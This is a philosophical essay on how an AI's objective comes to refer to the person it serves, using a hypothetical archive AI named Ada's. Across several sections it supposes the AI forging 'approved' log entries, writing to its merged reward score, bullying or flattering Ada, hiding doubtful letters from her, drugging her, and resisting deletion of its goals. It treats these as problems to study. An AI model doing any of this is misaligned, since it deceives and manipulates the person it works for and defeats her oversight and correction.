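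With a single log, Ada's AI is in the same position as the bacterium, and a disk fault plays the role of the bar magnet. Bergman (2024) regards semantic indeterminacy as an acceptable feature of teleosemantic theories. This is easier to accept for a bacterium than for an AI, whose developers worry about cases in which the log entry does not match the approval.

### Adding routes

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson illustrates Dretske's remedy with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. The image on the rat's retina and the sound of the rattle can each set off the same inner state. Because either can do so without the other, the state can't be about either one, which leaves the snake as the obvious candidate.

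A critic can reply that the state means the whole list, "snake-shaped image or rattling sound", as with Ada's four ways of approving under Fodor's theory. The critic could make the same reply if the bacteria had a light sensor as well as a magnet, since their state could then mean "magnetic north or reduced light".

Dretske answers that some animals can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. The rat may come to recognise snakes by smell, and later by some other cue, but the thing it recognises stays the same. No fixed list covers every cue that could come to set off the rat's internal state, so the state can't have the function of indicating the cues on such a list.

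In a teleosemantic theory, function determines content. Rats as a species have a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning adds, but none whose function is to respond to the finite list of stimuli a rat has at a given moment. It is therefore a mistake to think that the rat's state has two contents, the snake over a lifetime and the list today, and that Dretske simply prefers the first. Garson thinks Dretske's own wording encouraged this mistake.

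That correction leaves an objection that Garson doesn't discuss. The phrase "whatever stimuli learning has added" also describes nearby causes, and does so without listing them. The best reply is that a description that omits the snake can't explain why learning adds some stimuli and not others. The rat learns to use the smell because it occurs with the rattle and the sight, and these occur together because snakes produce all three. But this reply depends on how the rat acquires new channels, and an AI may acquire them differently.

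Slater (1990) argued in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, that requiring learning seems to deny representations to innate perceptual systems. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement for content in general, but he still required learning for the kind of content that explains behaviour, which is the kind that matters in an AI that might forge entries.

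### One response to many signals

Peter Schulte proposed a solution in 2018 that doesn't require new routes. He relied on perceptual constancy, the ability to respond to a thing in the same way despite large changes in stimulation. A toad's visual system responds the same way to an object one centimetre high whether its image on the retina spans 2 degrees or 32. An object of the right size is present in every case of a correct response, while the retinal image varies.

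In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher follow the philosopher Tyler Burge in explaining how constancy mechanisms work. A retinal image could have come from many objects, and the visual system settles on one by disregarding causes that are unlikely in its surroundings. Tables rarely change shape, so someone walking round a square table keeps seeing a square even though the retinal image changes.

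An AI could have something like constancy for approval. If Ada says "fine" when she is in a hurry, it may be high praise, but if she says it after staring at a letter for ten minutes, it may be a polite rejection. An AI that set S only in the first case would be following her opinion rather than the word.

Schulte adds two conditions. The first is that the content of the toad's state must be the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of its normal causes. Without this condition, the state might still mean a long disjunction of images. (Some philosophers use naturalness as a constraint on reference in general.) The second is that if several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one. In his example, an imaginary insect turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to snap at these insects only when they are red. "Red" and "rich in potassium"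 are equally natural, so the toad's state means "red" because the color is the more immediate cause.

Garson has three objections:

- Schulte's argument for constancy is really Dretske's argument for having many routes to one state. Constancy is a special case, usually confined to one sense, and Schulte gives no reason for the restriction.
- The naturalness condition is ad hoc. It stipulates that disjunctive contents don't count, whereas Dretske points to a fact about how some animals learn.
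- The insect raises a different problem. Redness and potassium are two properties of one object, so the question is how the toad represents the insect, not which link in the chain it represents.

To the reply that Schulte was only trying to explain perception, Garson answers that a more general theory is better if it works equally well. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that these criticisms fail. He also argued that Dretske's alternative isn't viable, because it faces an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. The appeal to open-ended learning does depend on an empirical assumption, since it doesn't help with a perceptual system that lacks such learning. And if a system gains a new function when it learns a new trigger, its functions at any moment might match its current list of triggers, which would undo Garson's correction.

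For Ada's purposes, Dretske's version has the advantage of covering a key, a voice and a gesture together. The empirical assumption is also safer, because developers can build an AI that learns new channels and check that it does, but the worry about changing functions remains.

Adams and Maher doubt that constancy is enough for representation. They argue that if a simple sensory response doesn't represent anything, a response that stays stable under more varied conditions isn't different enough to do so.

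### The brightest patch

Constancy may not even exclude nearby causes. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, imagines a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it next to a grey one that reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, the eye receives 6 from the white surface and 3 from the grey, and when the light drops to 3, it receives 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system could keep seeing the white surface as white by treating the brightest patch in view as white.

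The two occasions had no particular brightness in common, but on both the white surface was the brightest patch in view, which is a property of the light reaching the eye. Selection would favour responding to that property and responding to whiteness equally. Under uneven lighting, though, the brightest patch can be the grey surface. If light of 3 falls on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye receives 3 from the white and 4.5 from the grey, and the system takes the grey surface for white.

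Schulte's naturalness condition doesn't obviously help, since "brightest in view" isn't a disjunction. It is a relation between patches, but Balthazar argues that the causes of a surface's colour are relational too. The light a material absorbs depends on the gaps between the energy levels available to its electrons.

Ada could produce the same pattern by marking letters out of ten and halving her marks when she is tired. A good letter and a poor one would get 8 and 4 on an ordinary day, and 4 and 2 on a tired day. An AI that looked for the top mark in each batch would identify the letter she thought best on either day. But the top mark is a fact about the log, so a forged 10 would also qualify.

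Balthazar also points out that a constancy mechanism needs to have been at work during selection. If a creature's ancestors always lived under the same light, one stimulus accompanied every success, and an unused ability to cope with other lighting can't rule that stimulus out. By the same reasoning, it would not be enough for Ada's developers to install a microphone and a camera if she only ever used the key during training, because a keypress would still have accompanied every approval that counted.

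### When the channels become one score

None of these philosophers discusses a system that merges several channels before learning from them, so what follows extends their conditions to a new case. Suppose that the key, the microphone and the camera each report Ada's verdict correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Software takes the majority verdict and records 1 for approval or 0 for rejection, and the AI learns only from this number. If Ada later changes her mind, the software changes the number.

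The majority is right 99.3% of the time, so the score is better feedback than any one channel. But the AI is again in the bacterium's position, because every approval that sets S does so through a recorded 1. "The score is 1" isn't disjunctive, so the naturalness criterion can't exclude it, and the immediacy criterion favours it. If Ada also starts emailing her verdicts, the developers have added a new way to set the score, but the AI hasn't learned a new way to detect her approval, because the channels differ only in how they connect Ada to the score.

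Merging the signals into one score is a problem because it leaves the AI with no other signal from Ada to check the score against, not because it loses information about her. Suppose the keypress indicates approval, while her voice and gesture indicate rejection. If she approves half of all letters, there is a 95% chance that she disapproved of this one. An AI could work this out and treat the keypress as a mistake if it received the three signals separately, but not if it received only a wrong score.

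| What the AI receives | Nearby rival to Ada's approval as the content of S |
|---|---|
| One log entry | the entry |
| One score merged from several channels | the score |
| Several separate channels, fixed in advance | a finite list of signals |
| Several separate channels, with new ones learned | no fixed list |

One might object that brains merge signals too. The rat's brain combines sight and sound, and if the combined signal passes through one more cell before it triggers the snake state, that cell's activity is a single nearby cause. A defender of Dretske could say that the cell is part of the rat's detector and is itself about the snake. Ada's developers could likewise count the merging software as part of the AI. The score would then be an internal representation with three routes to Ada, and it would be false whenever she hadn't approved.

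This reply gives the score a standard of correctness, but redrawing the boundary doesn't change how the AI behaves. A rat can't directly set the cell in its own head, but an AI might be able to write to the score. If training had rewarded it for that, it would keep doing it wherever we drew the boundary.

Separate channels may also improve the AI's record of approval without improving its aim. An AI could watch Ada's face, hear her voice and read her emails, yet be trained only on a merged score. If the aim takes its content from the record, as Fodor supposed, it will be about whatever the channels have in common. If its content depends on the function it was selected for, the aim could be about the score, just as it could have been about the log entry.

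The answer depends largely on why the AI adopts new channels. Suppose it notices that Ada hums when she likes a letter. It might treat humming as approval because humming predicts a score of 1. Humming would then be a route to the score, and the AI would drop it if the score stopped following the humming, even if Ada still hummed only over good letters. Alternatively, the AI might adopt humming because it goes with what she says, how she looks and which letters she later shows to visitors. Humming would then be a route to whatever explains all of these. Developers could distinguish the two cases by giving the AI random scores for a week and checking whether it still treated humming as a sign of approval.

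An AI could also help keep its channels reliable. The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues that a local state can keep meaning something distant if a system detects and corrects errors in the connection between them. Ada's AI would be doing this if it saw her frown at a letter marked "approved" and asked her to check the entry. An AI that aimed only at the entry would have no reason to ask, unless it expected her to find the mistake anyway.

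### Why stop at Ada?

Neander proposed a rule that favours distant causes even when there is only one channel. As Garson describes it, if one candidate for a state's content carries information about another, and not the reverse, the second is the content. Martinez puts the rule in terms of functions in a review of Neander's 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*. A state refers to a cow rather than the light from it if the system has the function of responding to cows by responding to the light, but not the function of responding to the light by responding to cows.

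"Information" here means little more than causation. One event carries information about another if the second caused the first. The rule therefore depends on the direction of causation, not on how many bits are transmitted. Martinez objects by citing the theorem that favoured the log over Ada's judgement, but Neander's rule doesn't use that measure of information. In Neander's sense, the merged score carries information about Ada's approval, but not the reverse. So if training selected the AI to respond to her approval at all, her approval takes precedence over the score under the rule.

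The problem is that the rule also applies beyond Ada. Suppose the archive's director sent her a memo telling her to keep the letter-writers' spelling mistakes, and the memo shaped her view of what a good transcription is. Her approvals carry information about the memo, but the memo carries none about her approvals. The rule therefore seems to move the content from Ada to the memo, then to the director, and then to whatever persuaded the director.

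Schulte invented the potassium insect to make this objection. The insect's redness carries information about its potassium, so the rule selects potassium, although Neander wanted perception to represent visible surfaces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, smell may provide real examples. Garson answers that redness and potassium are two properties of one object. This does not help in the archive case, because Ada's judgement and the memo are not properties of the same thing.

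Neander can reply that her rule applies only to causes that the system was already selected to respond to. Balthazar explains that these have to be *triggering* causes, in Dretske's sense. Turning the key triggers a car to start, while the design of the engine is a structuring cause, which explains why turning the key has that effect. In the archive case, Ada's verdict on a letter triggers S. A memo that stayed the same throughout training is more like the design of the engine, since it explains why she approves of letters with the old spelling, and the AI never had to respond to a change in it.

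This excludes only the memo that is easiest to exclude. A note from the director telling Ada to pass one particular letter would be a trigger. The letter is also a trigger, because its accuracy leads to her approval whenever she judges it correctly. Neander's rule would then select the letter's accuracy over Ada's opinion of it.

Schulte's immediacy condition could stop the search for a common cause sooner. He uses it to choose between equally natural causes, but we could extend it to choose the nearest cause that all the channels share. If we trace the causes back from S, the key, the microphone and the camera are separate, and the first cause they share is something in Ada. The memo and the letter are also shared causes, but they lie further back. This combined rule requires the channels to reach the AI separately, because otherwise the nearest shared cause is the merged score.

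The extension favours the person when several channels lead to one person, but it gives a different result when the feedback comes from several people. If Ada's colleague Ben also starts judging letters, and his verdicts reach the AI separately from hers, the channels no longer all share a cause in Ada. Their nearest shared cause is now the letter, or the memo if Ada and Ben both follow it. Adding people therefore favours whatever they are all responding to. For a language model with many raters, that might be the facts, if the raters check them, or the developers' instructions to the raters.

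### A judgement, a body or a person

So far the shared cause has been "something in Ada", and there is more than one candidate.

Suppose someone stands behind her chair and threatens her unless she approves a bad letter. She presses the key, says "good" and nods. All three channels report approval, but she disapproves of the letter. Their shared cause is her decision to signal approval, which is nearer to S than her judgement is. Under the nearest-shared-cause rule, the objective is therefore about that decision, and an AI that bullied or flattered her into giving approval would have achieved its objective. A fourth button wouldn't help, because the same decision would control it. An extra channel would help if her decision didn't control it, as with a wince, or if she used it at another time, as with an email sent after the threat had passed.

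Her body is also common to all three channels, but it is a standing condition rather than a trigger, because it is there whether or not she approves. Some event in her brain does trigger the signals. If that event is her judgement, we don't have to choose between the event and the judgement, just as we don't have to choose between Ada and the archive's founder. If the event is only her decision to signal, it raises the same problem as the threat.

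Later correction involves more of the person. Suppose Ada approves a letter on Monday, then finds a misread date on Thursday and withdraws her approval. The two judgements conflict, but both rest on her standard for a good transcription, which she applied carelessly on Monday and properly on Thursday. An AI that treats Thursday's message as showing that Monday's approval was a mistake is aiming at something more lasting than a verdict. But an AI could instead count the two messages separately, as one success and one failure. It would then have a reason to keep Ada from rereading letters, or to deliver the doubtful ones just before her holiday.

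Whether a message corrects an earlier one also depends on who sends it. If Ada writes on Thursday, she has changed her mind, but if her twin Ida writes, the sisters disagree. To treat these messages differently, the AI has to keep track of one individual from Monday to Thursday, which it needn't do just to detect approval. It would still have to recognise Ada by her voice, her face and the way she writes, and Ida might match her in all three. Extra channels make impersonation harder, but as far as the AI could detect, an impostor who could use all of them would be just as good a common cause as Ada.

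## Does naming the person in words fix the reference?

Developers often tell current AI systems in ordinary language whom to serve, so the developers of Ada's AI could write, "Transcribe these letters to Ada's satisfaction." "Ada" refers to the woman whose parents gave her that name, not to an impostor, however good the imitation. The sentence is therefore about her, and not about the log or her twin Ida, even if no camera or microphone could tell the twins apart. If the AI's objective could take on the sentence's meaning, it would be about Ada herself, which the developers couldn't achieve with causes, statistics or extra channels.

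### How "Ada" comes to name Ada

On an older theory, which philosophers trace to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whoever fits the information speakers associate with it. Kripke argued that people often refer successfully with the wrong information. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a student who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he is wrong, because he is talking about Peano. On the older theory, his use of "Peano" would refer to Gödel, who fits the information Luke has, and his text would be true.

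Kripke's alternative has two stages. First, someone names a thing, either in its presence or by describing it. Then speakers pass the name on. They needn't remember where they heard it or be able to tell its bearer from anyone else, but when they learn the name, they must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so this use doesn't refer to the emperor.

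Ada's parents named her, her friends and colleagues passed the name on, and a developer heard it in a meeting and typed it into the instruction. Sound waves and computer files carried the name along the way, just as the key and the log carry her approvals. None of the speakers intended to talk about a sound wave, so their intentions solve the distality problem for the name. But intentions already have content, so Kripke's account explains what words are about by relying on what people have in mind. That is acceptable for an instruction, which has only derived content anyway, but it means Kripke's account isn't a naturalistic account of content.

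Hilary Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts for the meaning of general words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they are still wrong if they call an elm a "beech", because they use the word for whatever the experts use it for. Suppose Ada's developers ask for a "diplomatic transcription", the archivists' term for one that keeps the original spelling and abbreviations. They have asked for that kind of transcription even if one of them thinks "diplomatic" means tactful.

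### What was named, and whether the name stays put

Someone who points at Ada also points at a body, a job holder and an account owner. Something has to make the name stand for the person rather than one of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the namer has to name the thing *as* something.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises a similar problem about the word "water". Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. People there use "water" for XYZ, and the usual explanation is that the word's history there involves XYZ, while its history here involves H2O. Ostertag accepts that this explains why our word doesn't mean XYZ. But it doesn't explain why our word doesn't mean oxygen, since every event in its history that involved H2O also involved oxygen. An explanation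 of why one thing happened *rather than* another has to cite a difference between them, and the word's history contains no such difference between H2O and oxygen.

Appealing to experts doesn't obviously help. Chemists encounter oxygen whenever they encounter water. Ostertag also points out that what they mean by "water" varies from one experiment to another. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a flask will accept ordinary water, but in some studies the exact mix of isotopes matters.

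Human habits settle what kind of thing "Ada" names, because parents name children as people and everyone who learns the name knows this. This is harder to settle when developers introduce Ada to the AI by sitting her in front of a camera, creating a login and typing "This is Ada. Work for her." The AI needs some idea of what kind of thing it is being introduced to. A category such as "person" would be enough, but it brings back a little of the description that Kripke's account was supposed to make unnecessary.

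Even if a naming succeeds, the name may later come to refer to something else. In a 1973 paper that most discussions of names still cite (Sainsbury 2025), Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it, and it became the name of the island. Nobody intended a change, so on Kripke's account it seems the name should still refer to the mainland. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the 16th century and explains how the case differs from Kripke's own example of a speaker who is misinformed about Gödel. The explanation relies on the distinction between intentions about a particular thing and intentions about whatever fits a description. A sailor looking at the island intends to talk about *that island*, whatever earlier speakers meant.

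Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Cappelen and Dever retell his story of a youth nicknamed Turnip, who leaves his village. Years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first most of what they believe about "Turnip" comes from the youth, so they are wrong about who the stranger is. As they get to know the stranger, he becomes the main source of their beliefs, and the name eventually comes to refer to him.

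An AI's notes on the people it works for could go through the same change. If Ida quietly took over her sister Ada's desk, the AI's file on "Ada" would slowly fill with Ida's habits and opinions. On Kripke's account, the file would still be about Ada but would contain more and more mistakes, whereas on Evans's it would come to be about Ida. The flexibility of Evans's account is a drawback for the developers, because an impostor who stayed long enough would become the person the notes were about.

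Evans's account also leaves the distality problem unsolved. Everything in the file may have come through the log, so the log has some claim to be its dominant source. Evans did not think dominance depended only on the amount of information, and Cappelen and Dever think it depends partly on what interpreters care about. People who care about Ada will count her as the dominant source, but they can't infer from that what the AI will pursue.

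### Do a language model's own words refer?

A person wrote "Ada" in the instruction with ordinary intentions, so that use of the name raises no special puzzle. But the AI also writes the name, for example in a note or plan that includes "Ada dislikes modernised spelling". Whether words produced by an AI refer has been disputed since well before 2026.

Mandelkern and Linzen compare a trail that ants leave in the sand, which happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with a text message in which Luke writes the same sentence. Luke's message is about Peano, but the trail isn't about anyone. This must be because a chain of uses connects Luke's word to the man, not because Luke knows a lot about him. Language models learn from text that people wrote as part of such chains, which suggests that the models' words could refer too, even though the models have never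 met anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen support this with the example of an imaginary man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write back fluently, most people would say he could refer to Peano. But speakers may need at least an implicit intention to use words as their community does, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one.

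Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model doesn't need this intention. In Kripke's account, he says, the intention rules out cases like the aardvark by ensuring that new uses of a name continue the old ones. People's intentions matter because people can choose to depart from earlier usage. A language model's designers built it to use words as its training texts do, which provides the same continuity. Koch adds that a speaker who has learned a name doesn't need a fresh intention for each use, as long as they don't intend to use it differently.

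Koch also considers names that are new to a model when a user types them in a conversation, as Ada's may be to her AI. The model could take over the name's reference from the user, but only within that conversation, because most systems don't add users' messages to their training data.

Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's route needlessly controversial. He has objected that models don't use words in "just the same way" as people, since models work with statistical patterns and can't see the things they describe. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim concerns what designers built the models to do, not how the models do it. This is a good reply to Green, but it means that much of the argument depends on the designers' purposes.

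Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, bases reference entirely on those purposes. He denies that training connects a model to chains of communication. On his view, training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. He argues that a model's words can still be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat's display can be correct about the temperature. The output of an accidental duplicate of the model would therefore mean nothing. His description of training relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on it. He and Koch agree that a model needs no intentions of its own to refer if its designers built it for the right purpose.

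Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke differently, suggesting that training can replace the naming ceremony. SmartCredit, their imaginary credit-scoring network, represents high risk because its training rewarded it for matching cases that someone had labelled "high risk". They also consider a case where the programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". SmartCredit may then represent "high risk or one of those three people" if the actual labels determine what it represents, but it represents high risk if Pat's intentions do.

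The same choice arises with the labels in the archive. The labels could include every entry, even those made by the cat, or only the entries Ada made to express her approval. The second reading gives the developers the answer they want, but it depends on what Ada had in mind.

Against all these proposals, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean nothing unless whoever produces them has the right intentions. Suppose a cricket bat is stuck in the window, and Sita, who thinks it is an animal, says that a bat is stuck there. She has said something false, even though the other meaning of "bat" would have made her sentence true. Her intention settles which meaning counts, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model has nothing that could do this. People attribute meaning to its output, often usefully, as they might to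 the ants' trail.

They don't require the speaker to think explicitly about meaning. Luke's use of "Peano" would qualify if a concept he acquired from the article explained why he used the name. But they argue that a model can't have such concepts, because it converts text into numbered fragments and learns only how those fragments tend to occur together. The word "bat" gets the same code for the animal and the cricket bat, and the name "Muhammad" gets the same code for the millions of people who have it. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of what a model had learned about the name, then on Cappelen and Dever's theory the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. By the same reasoning, Ada's AI might be writing notes about Ada Lovelace.

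The argument from shared codes is weaker than it looks, because although a word may enter the network with the same code each time, the network then adjusts that code to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research from 2019 in which BERT, an early language model, represented different senses of a word in separate clusters. A model that has read "Ada runs the archive" has enough context to distinguish this Ada from Ada Lovelace. This doesn't answer the deeper objection that a difference between two codes doesn't make either of them *about* anyone.

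The objection has less force when the name comes from an instruction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful because the machine preserves what the writer meant. In discussing words like "tall", they also set aside cases in which a model's output relies on a user's prompt. When Ada's AI copies her name from the instruction into its plan, the name still comes from a developer who meant Ada. So there is a reasonable case that "Ada" refers to Ada in the AI's own notes, even if reference is less secure in much of what language models write.

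### From the word to the objective

It doesn't follow that the AI is trying to satisfy her. Wheeler mentions someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta. On Kripke's account, this person can still refer to the painter, and can truly report that people were talking about him. But if a friend asked them for a good Botticelli, they would go to a supermarket and look for pasta, even though the word refers to the painter.

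Ada's AI could be in a similar position. Its word "Ada" might refer to her, while in practice it treats "Ada is satisfied" as meaning that the log reads "approved". It could also understand the difference. Suppose it writes in its plan, "Ada would hate this letter, but the log will read 'approved'", and then forges the entry. The first half of that sentence is true only if "Ada" refers to Ada. So the word still refers to her, and the AI uses it to work out how to get an approval without pleasing her.

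The theories that make it easiest for a model's words to refer do so by requiring very little of the speaker. To refer to Peano, Luke needs almost no knowledge of him and no particular attitude towards him. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what Luke will do from the fact that his word refers to Peano.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) comes close to identifying this gap. Rhee accepts that a model's words may inherit reference from human use, but argues that this doesn't yet explain how the model must be organised internally for that reference to guide its behaviour. Rhee's answer is a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and ways of correcting mistakes, which training spreads across the model's weights. A model with a good profile of Paris can tell the French capital from Paris, Texas, and discuss either sensibly. This helps to explain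 how a name guides what a model writes. But Ada's AI could have an excellent profile of Ada and use it to plan the forgery.

For the instruction to give the AI an objective about Ada, at least four further things would have to be true:

1. The AI connects the name with one individual whom it represents, and not just with a string of letters or a login.
2. Its aim uses that same representation, so that what it pursues depends on whom the name stands for.
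3. It treats keypresses and log entries as evidence about her, which can be misleading.
4. The aim still controls what it does when the evidence and the entry disagree, even if forging an entry would be easier than doing the work.

Developers could test part of the second condition by replacing "Ada" with "Ben" in the instruction. If the AI kept seeking Ada's approvals, the name would have no influence on its aim. If it switched to Ben's, the name would have some influence, but the AI might be using it only to pick which log to watch. An AI that sought "approved" entries in whichever log had the right name on it would pass the test but fail the third condition.

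Koch's argument about design doesn't carry over from words to aims. Learning to predict human text penalises a model for using "Ada" in a way nobody else does, which steadily pushes it towards normal usage. Training on log entries instead strengthens whatever earns entries, and the AI can go on using the name correctly while this happens. Some training does reward following instructions, which might connect the AI's words to its aims, but that reward also comes from someone's verdict or from a score.

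On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stricter standard, Luke's word is about Peano because his concept of Peano explains why he uses the word. We could similarly say that the AI's aim is about Ada if the same representation explains both its use of her name and what it chooses to do *for her*. This would fit Fodor's idea that beliefs and desires share their symbols. The words "for her" matter because the forger also uses its representation of Ada in choosing what to do.

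Deference of the kind Putnam described could supply part of what is missing. If someone tells the person looking for pasta that Botticelli was a painter, that person will leave the supermarket, because they wanted whatever their friend meant by the word and were only guessing that it was pasta. An AI could likewise treat "the log reads 'approved'" as its best guess at what Ada's satisfaction involves, and abandon that guess on learning that the disk was faulty. To do this, it would have to let the correction change its aim, not just its understanding of the word. Otherwise it might accept that "satisfaction" means what people say it means and still prefer the log entry.

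### "Ada" and "the user"

Many instructions identify the person the AI should help by role, such as "the user", "the customer" or "the account holder", rather than by name. A role description refers to whoever has the role at the time, while a name still refers to the same person after someone else takes over the role. The table shows whom the AI would have to satisfy under four versions of the instruction.

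| What happens | "Ada" | "the archivist" | "the account holder" | "whoever is typing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada works at her own desk | Ada | Ada | Ada | Ada |
| Ida secretly uses Ada's login for a day | Ada | Ada | Ada | Ida |
| Ada retires and Ben takes her job, using her old login | Ada | Ben | Ada | Ben |
| The director takes over the account, and Ada works on | Ada | Ada | the director | Ada |

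"The user" could mean any of the last three, and developers may never have decided which. If it means whoever is typing, it refers to whoever controls the input channel, who might be Ida, a thief with a password, or another AI agent. An AI that obeyed the thief would be following its instruction exactly, and if another AI agent were typing, the objective would not be about a person at all.

Some descriptions also change their reference from place to place. Cappelen and Dever imagine Lockdown, a program that tells people whether it is safe to go outdoors. Its output "safe" is about Oslo when given in Oslo, and would be about Stockholm if given there. "The user" works similarly. If developers install copies of one AI in 50 archives, the same instruction can direct each copy to a different person, which no single name could do. And if Ada retires, the archive probably wants the AI to work for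 Ben. The developers may therefore want a combination, such as "Ada, for as long as she is the archivist".

A name doesn't remove the need to recognise its bearer. Wheeler imagines that he and his son, who are both called Samuel, share an email account and get messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is about whichever of them filled in the form at the bank, even if nobody there is thinking of either man when it goes out. But suppose the son opens an offer meant for his father and accepts it. If the bank's program checks only the account, it will treat the son, or anyone else who can use the account, as the customer, even though the name in the message refers to the father.

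Cappelen and Dever consider a similar possibility for SmartCredit. When it assesses Lucie, the mortgage applicant, its output may mean only that *something* with a long list of properties is high risk, and the bank adds the assumption that this is Lucie. Ada's AI might likewise be trying to satisfy whoever has the right password, voice and typing style, with the developers adding the assumption that this is Ada. Even if the instruction contained her name, the objective could still have the form of a role description.

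Whether naming Ada fixes the reference depends on how the AI uses the signs that identify her, such as her password. Suppose the AI learns from a reliable message that someone has stolen the password. If it was using the password as evidence that it was dealing with Ada, it now has a reason to stop and check. If its objective is to satisfy whoever has the password, the theft gives it no reason to stop, because the thief has the password. To use the password as evidence, the AI must represent Ada as distinct from her login, as someone who exists even when she is logged out.

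## Can the AI's own model of the world supply the reference?

To represent Ada as someone who exists even when she is logged out, an AI needs a world model, which is an internal representation of how the causes of its inputs are arranged and behave. Its objective could then refer to her by description. The AI could aim for the approval of "the person whose judgements cause these inputs" and treat keypresses and log entries as evidence about that person. Philosophers call this approach descriptivism, and Frege and Russell's older theory of names is an example. AI alignment researchers have worked on similar ideas since at least 2001, mostly without using that term.

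### Goals as hypotheses

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wanted to explain how an AI could accept corrections to its own goals. An AI that regards its goals as correct by definition has a reason to resist. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. It predicts that its future self would then fulfil only two of the three, so it stops them. Yudkowsky's alternative, "external reference semantics", treats the content of a goal as a hypothesis about something outside the AI. He distinguished three ways in which an AI might think of what it is trying to achieve. For Ada's AI, they would be:

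1. "I am trying to achieve whatever I have stored under 'approval'." The AI can succeed by storing something easier there.
2. "I am trying to get letters marked 'approved'." Changing the stored definition no longer helps, but the AI will resist a developer who tells it that the definition is wrong.
3. "I am trying to achieve something outside me, and 'letters marked approved' is my best description of it so far." The AI gains nothing by changing the description, and it welcomes corrections as information.

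Yudkowsky illustrated the third way with a programmer's messages. An AI is 90% sure that some action is "Friendly", his word for what the programmers ultimately want from it. If the action is Friendly, the programmer will type "X is Friendly" 80% of the time. If it isn't, the programmer will type this by mistake 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 cases, the message appears in 72,000 where it is true and 100 where it is false, so reading it raises the AI's confidence from 90% to 99.86%. Silence would also raise it, from 90% to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to comment on unfriendly actions.

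By the same arithmetic, this AI has no reason to forge the message. The message is informative because the programmer is 80 times as likely to type it when it is true as when it is false. If the AI types the message itself, the message appears whether or not it is true, so the AI's confidence stays at 90%.

Yudkowsky warned that a system could seem to work like this and still lack external reference. Its programmers might attach a number to each goal, call it a probability, and let their messages raise or lower it. He thought that unless they designed the system very carefully, the goals would probably be "mere proxies" for the signals that adjust them. The design is also circular, because the AI has to believe that the programmers know what Friendliness is, and it learns this from what they type. Yudkowsky considered the circularity real but not fatal.

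An objective can also refer to the right person and still go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogues, an AI decides that its true goal is to maximise its programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and says it will rewire his brain. He objects that the things he is satisfied with matter, not his satisfaction. If Ada's AI drugged her so that she sincerely approved of every letter, it would be changing J itself, the first link of the approval chain, and its objective would still refer to the right thing under any theory of reference.

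### Goals defined over a model

Yudkowsky's proposal describes how a finished AI should think, but not how to train one. Arbital proposes a small test for a training method, though nobody had tried the test when the article was written. The environment has several hidden variables, including whether there is an apricot on the plate. At first the programmers restrict the AI's actions, for instance by clipping its output numbers to between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits, the AI gets a reward exactly when the apricot is there. When the programmers remove the limits, some of the newly available actions produce the reward more easily without an apricot.

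Ordinary training would presumably produce an AI that supplies apricots at first and then switches to the easier methods. A good training method would produce one that uses its new freedom to supply apricots more effectively. Switching off the AI's learning wouldn't count as a solution, because the AI has to keep getting better at the task. A tamper-proof sensor wouldn't count either, because a capable enough AI could put a screen in front of any camera.

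One way to attempt the test is to identify the hidden cause while the AI is still passive and can't interfere with the signals. Another is to give the AI a second signal that marks fake ways of earning the reward, then switch that signal off to see whether the AI still avoids them. Yudkowsky commented that the second approach would be easier to try but might only teach the AI not to carry out one kind of interference itself. He had more hope that an AI aimed at the hidden cause would keep supplying apricots if a stranger began tampering with the reward button.

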